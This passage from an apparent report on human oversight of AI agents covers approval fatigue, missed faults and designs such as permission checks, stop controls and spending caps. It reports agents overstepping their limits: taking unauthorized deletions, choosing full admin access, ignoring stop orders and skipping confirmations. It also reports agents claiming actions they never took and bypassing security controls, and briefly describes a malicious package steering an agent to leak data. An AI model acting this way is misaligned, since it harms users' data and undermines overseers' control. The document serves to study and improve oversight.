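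Low average attention would not matter much if people noticed the risky requests and checked those closely. In the survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. But 86% of testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the swapped command, which was the kind of request that should have made them stop.

### How a repeated prompt stops registering

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some of this may be ordinary tiredness, but much of it is probably habituation, a weaker response to something that keeps repeating. Unlike a tired person, who responds less to everything, a habituated person responds less to the familiar thing and recovers when it changes or goes away for a while.

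Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues studied how people get used to computer security warnings. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), they repeatedly showed people the same warnings in an fMRI scanner. Activity in the brain areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. For *Your Memory Is Working Against You* (2016), they tracked people's eye movements and found that people scrutinized a warning less after only a few exposures.

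The researchers attribute this to memory. People unconsciously inspect a familiar image less because they already remember it. They may believe they have looked at a warning when they have mostly recognized it. If so, telling them to pay attention will help only up to a point, because they don't choose to look less.

The team also tested "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time they appear. Brain activity and eye movements declined more slowly with these than with warnings that always looked the same.

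*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Anderson and colleagues, followed people for longer. Over a five-day working week, attention to the warnings declined overall but recovered at least partly from one day to the next. The researchers then ran a three-week experiment in which people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings less often as the weeks passed, but the decline was slower among those whose warnings changed in appearance, and they were still heeding them more often at the end.

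The phone experiment is the closest of these to an agent's approval prompts because it measured what people did on their own devices. But agents prompt people far more often. Someone might install a few apps in a day, while a programmer can face dozens of prompts in one session, all identical except for the command. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment also appeared in an ordinary permission prompt.

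Changing how a prompt looks can make people look at it again, but it can't help them understand the command. Showing fewer prompts may not be enough either. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who answered every one, but they let more overreaching actions through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. They usually said yes at that point, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

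### Commands that reveal little

A person can read an approval prompt and still not know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some reports fall into both groups.

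The paper's example is "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. An overseer who approves it without opening the file doesn't know what that code will do. Willison describes a similar trap, in which a malicious package tells the agent to fetch files before running the tests. The command looks like normal preparation, but it would send the user's data to an attacker.

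Anthropic's experiment doesn't separate people who ignored the prompt from people who read it and misjudged it. The first group needs a reason to read prompts, and the second needs better information. Anthropic described the testers' commands as "clearly dangerous", which suggests that inattention was the larger problem there. Careful reading would probably help little with a command like "python3 setup.py".

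### Checks aimed at the wrong thing

Overseers who review finished work have more time than those who answer a prompt, but they can still miss a fault. Of 71 attempts by programmers, 43 left a hidden fault in the agent's code, usually with the programmer confident that the code was fine. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what the programmers did in those 43 attempts.

| What the programmer did | Failed attempts |
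|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the example supplied | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would reveal the fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the programmer never tested for a specific problem. Some asked the agent to check its own code. More checks like these would not have helped, because rerunning an example that works gives the same reassuring result every time. In five other failures, the evidence was on the screen but the programmer did not understand what it meant, much like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it.

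The participants wore eye-tracking glasses. Overall, their eyes paused on fewer points per minute when they fixed the fault than when they missed it (147 compared with 167). But among the 16 people who fixed one fault and missed another, eyes paused on slightly more points per minute during the successful attempt. The overall difference therefore seems to reflect which people succeeded, not how people move their eyes when they check well. Heart and breathing measurements did not separate successes from failures either.

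Time was a better sign, with successful attempts taking 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. But some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the fault, so the longer times are partly a result of finding it.

When the agent's code visibly failed the automatic checks, people may have become more alert, but only until the agent next produced correct code. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults (50%) when the fault came in the next task, but only one of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, people fixed about 40% of hidden faults both before and after a visible failure.

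The effect of feedback may have lasted longer. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the success rate on hidden faults rose from 28% to 51%. Participants checked about as often as before but targeted their checks better. Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone had done three tasks by then. Participants' average confidence hardly changed, from 4.2 out of five before the feedback to 4.1 after it.

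### Following an agent on the screen

An overseer who watches the agent live has to keep up with it as well as judge it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people supervise recordings of Operator, an early web agent from OpenAI. The websites contained "dark patterns", designs that steer visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent on eight others.

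The screen showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight of the 22 people described switching between the panels and often missing actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

People also tended to look only where the agent was working. One participant said that when the agent clicked on a product, "I did not even see other ones". The researchers call this attentional tunneling. It makes some mistakes very hard to catch, because an overseer who sees only the chosen product can't tell that a better one was next to it.

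Despite this, supervised agents did fairly well. Compared with people working alone, people supervising the agent avoided ten of the 16 kinds of dark pattern more often, four equally often and two less often. (The paper reports an improvement in 14, but its results show four of those as ties.) Participants often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, so they could avoid a trap without noticing it. This is a reasonable approach for an overseer who can't follow everything, although it leaves some tasks unfinished. The participants could also pause a recording, which is easier than stopping a live agent.

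Better explanations may help people look in the right place sooner. *When Interfaces "Act for You"* (2026) tracked the eyes of 72 people using a shopping assistant. In some tasks the assistant only made recommendations, and in others it filled the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping itself. For about half the participants, it also previewed what it would do and gave a reason.

With the preview and reason, people looked at the cart and other controls about a third of a second sooner after the assistant acted. They also spent several seconds longer looking at its messages and trusted it more, but they were not reliably more or less likely to reverse its choices. The experiment measured attention and corrections, not missed errors, so the faster look may not have been a better check. The ratings may also be unreliable, because the paper reports an average of 5.18 for one group on a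 scale described as ending at five.

People may be least likely to notice the agent failures they most want to catch. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 23 types of failure from users' posts on Reddit and had 73 experienced users rate written examples. The more severe participants considered a type of failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice. The rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. The types rated as severe and hard to notice included bypassing a security control and reporting an action that the agent had never taken.

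These ratings are opinions about scenarios and don't test what people notice. People may also consider a failure more severe because it is hard to notice and can therefore do damage for longer. Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as milder and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it did. That could be misleading, because people can't report experiencing a failure they missed.

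People also have trouble recalling agents' failures. Before seeing the examples, only about half the participants could describe a specific time when an agent had let them down in one of these ways. Thirteen of the 16 who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. An overseer who estimates an agent's error rate from memory will therefore probably guess too low and check too seldom.

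### Whether overseers get worse with practice

Mitchell and colleagues take the most pessimistic view, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that people who answer prompt after prompt stop reading them, and that people who leave the work to agents eventually lose the skills they need to judge it. A company could make this worse by training its agents on users' approvals. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed plans, the training will reward agents for producing them, whether or not they are sound.

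Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

Another reply is that experienced users still oversee agents, but differently. In Anthropic's usage data, they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52% said they check the result at the end. Someone who ignores routine prompts but reads the final changes closely may be using their time well, as long as the agent can't do anything irreversible before that review.

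This reply shows that people remain active, but the failed checks in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that activity is a poor guide to what they catch. In a small test of both positions, the same study found that people who had used AI agents more were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden faults, although the more optimistic view might suggest that experience would make them better overseers. Programming skill did seem to matter, with success rates of 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

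Mitchell and colleagues could still be right about the longer term. If programmers who rely on agents for years lose some of their skill, they will probably miss more faults. Much of the evidence for such a loss comes from self-reports and from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with AI. Skill loss also differs from habituation, because attention to a familiar warning partly recovers overnight, but a break from prompts will not restore the skill of a programmer who no longer writes code. Researchers would have to test the same overseers repeatedly over months or years to find out how much skill they lose.

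## Designs that limit the cost of a lapse

Overseers will look away, and they will sometimes miss a wrong action even while watching. Designers can reduce the harm these lapses cause. Some designs shorten the time away (T), the time to re-orient (r) or the time to stop the agent (s). Others delay the point of irreversible harm (h). Spending caps change none of these times but limit the damage directly.

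### Prompts that hold an action

An unanswered approval prompt keeps h from starting, so a long absence only delays the work. That protection ends once the overseer answers. If they approve carelessly, h starts just when they think the matter is settled and have stopped watching.

Designs also differ in whether ordinary software or the model itself triggers a prompt. In Claude Code's Manual mode, software holds the action for approval whether or not the model identifies a risk. OpenAI instead trained Operator, its early web agent, to ask before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, in a test of 607 tasks, the agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. In the other 8%, there was no prompt for even a careful user to refuse.

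OpenAI also ran the model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 mistakes, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, a wrong food order, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and two bulk removals of email labels. OpenAI reports that its safeguards, mainly the prompts, cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Because that is so close to 92%, OpenAI probably assumed that users catch every mistake they are asked about. A user who caught half of them would cut the risk by 46%, and one who did no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment would cut it by about an eighth.

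The agent has to prompt the overseer before it acts. If it asks after an irreversible step, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange notification rather than control.

A prompt can also be out of date by the time the overseer answers it. Suppose an agent asks at six in the evening to delete 40 duplicate customer records, and the overseer agrees the next morning. By then, a colleague may have attached new orders to some of them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that after the overseer answers, the software check every step that depends on the answer against the current state of things before running it.

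### When nobody answers

If the overseer never answers, the agent can keep waiting, treat the silence as a no, or treat it as a yes.

Having the agent wait for an answer is safest for the held action, but an overnight job may get stuck on its first question. Treating silence as a no after, say, ten minutes lets the agent try something else, but it can also leave a job half done, with files gone from the old folder and not yet listed in the new one. If silence means yes, the prompt only delays the action, and h starts when the time runs out. An overseer who is still away then is no better off than one who approved the action without reading the prompt.

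According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, ChatGPT agent, the product that absorbed Operator, could in some cases continue when the user did not give the feedback it had asked for, but it needed the user for steps such as checking out a shopping cart. This division is sensible as long as the software correctly identifies which questions need the user's answer. An agent can safely guess which font the user prefers, but the choice of which account to use may look just as minor and matter much more.

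Automated checks can also fail to return a verdict, and in Claude Code's auto mode the action then does not run. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a stronger model replaced the usual checking model. The stronger model allowed only one of 24 unauthorized actions, compared with ten for the usual model. But it refused to judge any of the 197 requests that reached the slower, second stage of the check, so the software blocked them all. This default kept the agent safe mostly by stopping it from working, and in a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

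### Pausing when the user leaves

Operator had a presence check called watch mode, which worked on the same principle as the train driver's pedal. On sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email services, the agent paused automatically when the user became inactive or left the page. The user could resume the task on returning.

Watch mode limits T to the time the software takes to detect that the user has gone. If the software waits for 30 seconds of inactivity (an assumed figure) and the agent acts every five seconds, the agent takes six unwatched actions before it pauses.

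The check is crude because activity and an open page are poor signs of attention. A user reading closely may not touch the mouse for a minute, while one on the phone may nudge it now and then. Watch mode also takes away much of the reason for using an agent, since a user who has to watch it sort email can't use that time for something else.

The products known to have used watch mode have been withdrawn or scheduled for shutdown. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists watch mode among the agent's safeguards, but now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available and directs people to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a similar feature that paused the agent on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching, according to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would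 stop working on August 9, 2026.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT's current cloud browser requires permission for each new website and separate confirmation before consequential actions. In both cases the agent waits for an answer without checking whether anyone is watching, although OpenAI may still use a presence check on some sites. Anthropic's browser extension requires approval for every action on certain websites, according to the *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. This stops the agent when the user leaves the room as reliably as watch mode did, but a long run of prompts also encourages users to click without thinking.

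### Delays and undo

In 2024 Shishir Patil, Tianjun Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge a command before it runs. They proposed letting agents act first, as long as the software could undo the action or, failing that, limit the damage.

Making actions reversible or delaying them lengthens h. If an agent sends a wrong email and the first visible sign is the sending, h is zero. If the mail system holds every message for ten minutes, h becomes ten minutes, and an overseer who needs two minutes to understand and cancel the message can look away for eight. But every message then goes out ten minutes late, including replies that customers are waiting for.

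Some undo features are already common. Claude Code keeps copies of the files it edits, and Railway extended its 48-hour recovery window after the PocketOS deletion. But an undo feature helps only if it covers the method the agent uses to make a change and someone knows it exists. Even then, restoring the data doesn't recover the time lost, as PocketOS found.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* lists emails to third parties, payments, changes to production databases, and code released to live systems as examples of irreversible actions. Some of these are easier to undo than others. A shop may refund a payment and a backup may restore a database, but a sender can't take back an email once the recipient has read it. Operator's mistakes show how hard it can be to tell which actions are reversible. Correcting the date of a medication reminder takes seconds, but it doesn't help if the patient has already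 missed the dose. Putting labels back on emails is easy only if somebody knows which emails had them.

Designers can avoid some of this by choosing which actions an agent can take. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that two sets of permitted actions can look equally capable but differ greatly in how much damage they allow and how well a person can undo it. An agent that can draft emails but not send them still does most of the work of answering email, and h starts only when a person presses "send".

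Another option is to try the action on a copy first. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in an isolated sandbox and reports the effects to an AI approver before the command can affect the real system. In one test, a user asked for a database update, but the agent's command would also have deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

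The reports did not lengthen the median approval, which took 3.2 seconds with a report and 3.3 seconds for the same approver without one. They are also short enough for a person to read, with a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, or perhaps 150 words. The method suits files and databases, where the software can make a copy and detect what changes. It is much less useful for an email, because an email's most important effect is on the person who reads it.

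### Stop controls outside the conversation

When Summer Yue typed orders to stop, her agent received them as more text in the conversation, which an agent may process late or fail to follow. A control outside the conversation can end the agent's process, cut its network connection or cancel its credentials, whatever the model is doing at the time. In a case study on OpenClaw, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running the kill switch separately from the agent, so the agent cannot tamper with it.

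A better stop control shortens only s, but that can greatly increase how long the overseer can safely be away. If h is 60 seconds and r is 20, the overseer can be away for 10 seconds when stopping takes 30 seconds, and for 38 seconds when it takes two. The control also has to be within reach, because s includes the time it takes to get to it, such as the trip home if the only working switch is on a computer there.

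Queued deletions may keep running on another system after an overseer ends the agent's process. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists pausing the agent, revoking its credentials and restoring a safe state as separate abilities an overseer needs.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can do damage, and people who know this may hesitate. A pause that the overseer can lift does much less harm. It might help people like the drivers on Volvo's test track, who noticed the obstacle but waited to see what the car would do.

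A stop control works only once somebody decides to use it, and an alarm can bring that decision forward by calling the overseer back. *CURA* (2026) presents a monitor that watches a computer-use agent from outside for signs of trouble in its effort, its stated reasoning and the changes on its screen. The researchers used successful runs to set the alarm's threshold, so that false alarms would stay within a chosen limit. In their test, a stronger AI model stepped in after an alarm on 38 runs. It rescued 23 of the 70 runs that would otherwise have failed.

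That leaves 47 failures, and a person would probably take longer than a model to step in. The test also counted failed tasks rather than harmful ones. A monitor that looks for signs of struggle should do best with an agent that is stuck or repeating itself, and may well miss one that makes a quick, confident mistake.

### Caps between check-ins

A cap limits how much an agent can spend, delete or send before it needs a person's approval to continue. If an agent that buys supplies starts ordering the wrong item, wasting $2 a minute, a cap of $50 between check-ins will stop it within 25 minutes, even if its owner isn't watching.

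| Time away | Money lost without a cap | Money lost with a $50 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $20 | $20 |
| 25 minutes | $50 | $50 |
| 1 hour | $120 | $50 |
| 8 hours | $960 | $50 |

After 25 minutes, the loss no longer depends on T. A cap is easier to set than the checking interval calculated earlier, because the owner doesn't have to know how often the agent makes mistakes or how fast it works. But a cap will sometimes interrupt good work. If the agent properly spends $10 an hour, it will hit the cap every five hours.

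The $50 limit holds only if the software counts money when the agent commits it. Otherwise, a $10 monthly subscription fits under the cap and costs $120 over a year. Even then, three agents with a cap of $50 each can lose $150 in total, and an agent can lose another $50 every time the owner clicks "continue" without looking.

A spending cap also doesn't prevent harm from actions that cost nothing to perform, such as sending the request that deleted the PocketOS database or emailing an insult to a customer.

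*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 maintenance tasks in isolated test environments, limiting each run to $5 and ten minutes. The 127 runs that finished cost $16.09 in total, or about 13 cents each, so the spending limit was rarely relevant. Yet in those runs, the agent carried out 115 actions on things it had no authority to change.

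Separate caps can cover other kinds of harm. With a limit of 20 deletions, Yue would have lost 20 emails instead of hundreds, as long as the software counted emails and not commands, since one command can move a whole batch to the trash. But a limit on the number of deletions doesn't account for how much each one destroys. Even a cap of one deletion would not have protected PocketOS, because the one thing the agent deleted held everything. Where a single action can do that much damage, the only useful cap is zero, so a person has to approve each such action.

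### Approving a plan first

Approving a plan lets the overseer decide while they are still paying attention. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, in which 48 people oversaw agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved.

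Agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening when such an action became visible did not improve as much. According to Chen and colleagues, intervention depended partly on whether people could tell that a risky moment called for their judgment. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

This fits with Claude Code's users rejecting plans far more often than single commands. It fits less well with Yan's experiment, in which setting rules in advance worked worse than answering every prompt. This may be because a plan describes particular steps, while each of Yan's rules had to cover a category of actions.

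A plan covers only what its author foresaw. A plan for the agent's task at PocketOS probably would not have mentioned searching for another token. The design works better if the software holds the agent to the plan and prompts the overseer again when the agent departs from it. This adds a prompt, but the overseer has an obvious reason to read it.

### Summaries for a returning overseer

Someone who comes back after an hour may have a long log to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, that looked for ways to make this easier. The participants all worked at a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent browses the web and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

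In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary log. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common error, which it made six times, was to estimate the price for a child after failing to find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right figure. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back".

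The second study asked people to judge finished answers, each shown with one of three kinds of summary. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it was a short text linked to the evidence, and 65% when it was a checklist of the answer's requirements, plus the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can look reasonable even when one of its steps used the wrong number.

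For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the log and compared it with the ordinary version.

| | Ordinary log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people recognized a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few people, the differences in accuracy and time could both be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence was the largest effect, and it was only just statistically significant. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement caused it. They had added the marks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. Such a summary may shorten r while making the overseer's conclusion less reliable.

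Even with the checklist, people needed almost four minutes to judge a single finished answer, and they might have taken longer without a timer that turned red after five minutes. Judging a whole answer takes more work than noticing that an agent is in the wrong folder, so r will often be shorter than this. But the 20 or 30 seconds assumed in the earlier examples may be too short for an overseer who returns to a long log.

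### What auto mode catches

Auto mode's check works at any hour, so it doesn't lapse when the human overseer looks away. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked the step.

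After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If it hits three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. An agent running overnight may therefore spend the rest of the night waiting for approval, which is the right outcome after repeated blocks.

The check now covers a large share of use. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, and in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. At Gusto, the check blocks at least one action in about one session in ten.

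Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

But the safety system may not flag both kinds of session equally often. Suppose it flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 262 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Both groups would then contain about six seriously harmful sessions per 10,000, and auto mode would be no safer. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the rate of harm across all sessions.

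When Anthropic launched the feature, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the check might allow a risky action if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous tasks. A typical one asked the agent to clean up old jobs within a range of ticket numbers, where some of the matching jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized actions. Some kinds of action skip the check. Among the actions it did check, auto mode allowed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. The agent completed 33% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 30% with no permission checks.

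These rates apply when a request doesn't specify what the agent may touch. For ordinary use, Anthropic had reported that the check missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones.

In November 2026 Yang and colleagues repeated the test on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's check allowed 54% of the unauthorized actions, Codex's allowed 93% and Qwen Code's allowed 80%. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of the permitted actions than of the unauthorized ones, although the differences could be due to chance. When the researchers submitted the same 24 unauthorized actions to Claude Code's check three times, it allowed 13, then 10, then 16.

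The researchers found that in 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions, the agent had broken a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything its tools had returned, so no check could have applied it reliably. A person reading the prompt might have, because the person who asks for a cleanup usually knows whose files they mean.

So the researchers added one statement of the limits to each request and submitted the same actions again. For example, they specified that the agent could delete only files in the test area belonging to a certain person and project.

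| Check | Unauthorized actions allowed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The statement improved the agents' own behavior even more. The three agents repeated all the tasks with the limits spelled out, for a total of 384 runs, and none proposed an unauthorized action.

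Users can't expect results this good, because the researchers derived the statements from the test's answer key. A user has to think of each limit in advance, and someone who has forgotten that colleagues keep files in the same folder won't write a rule to protect those files.
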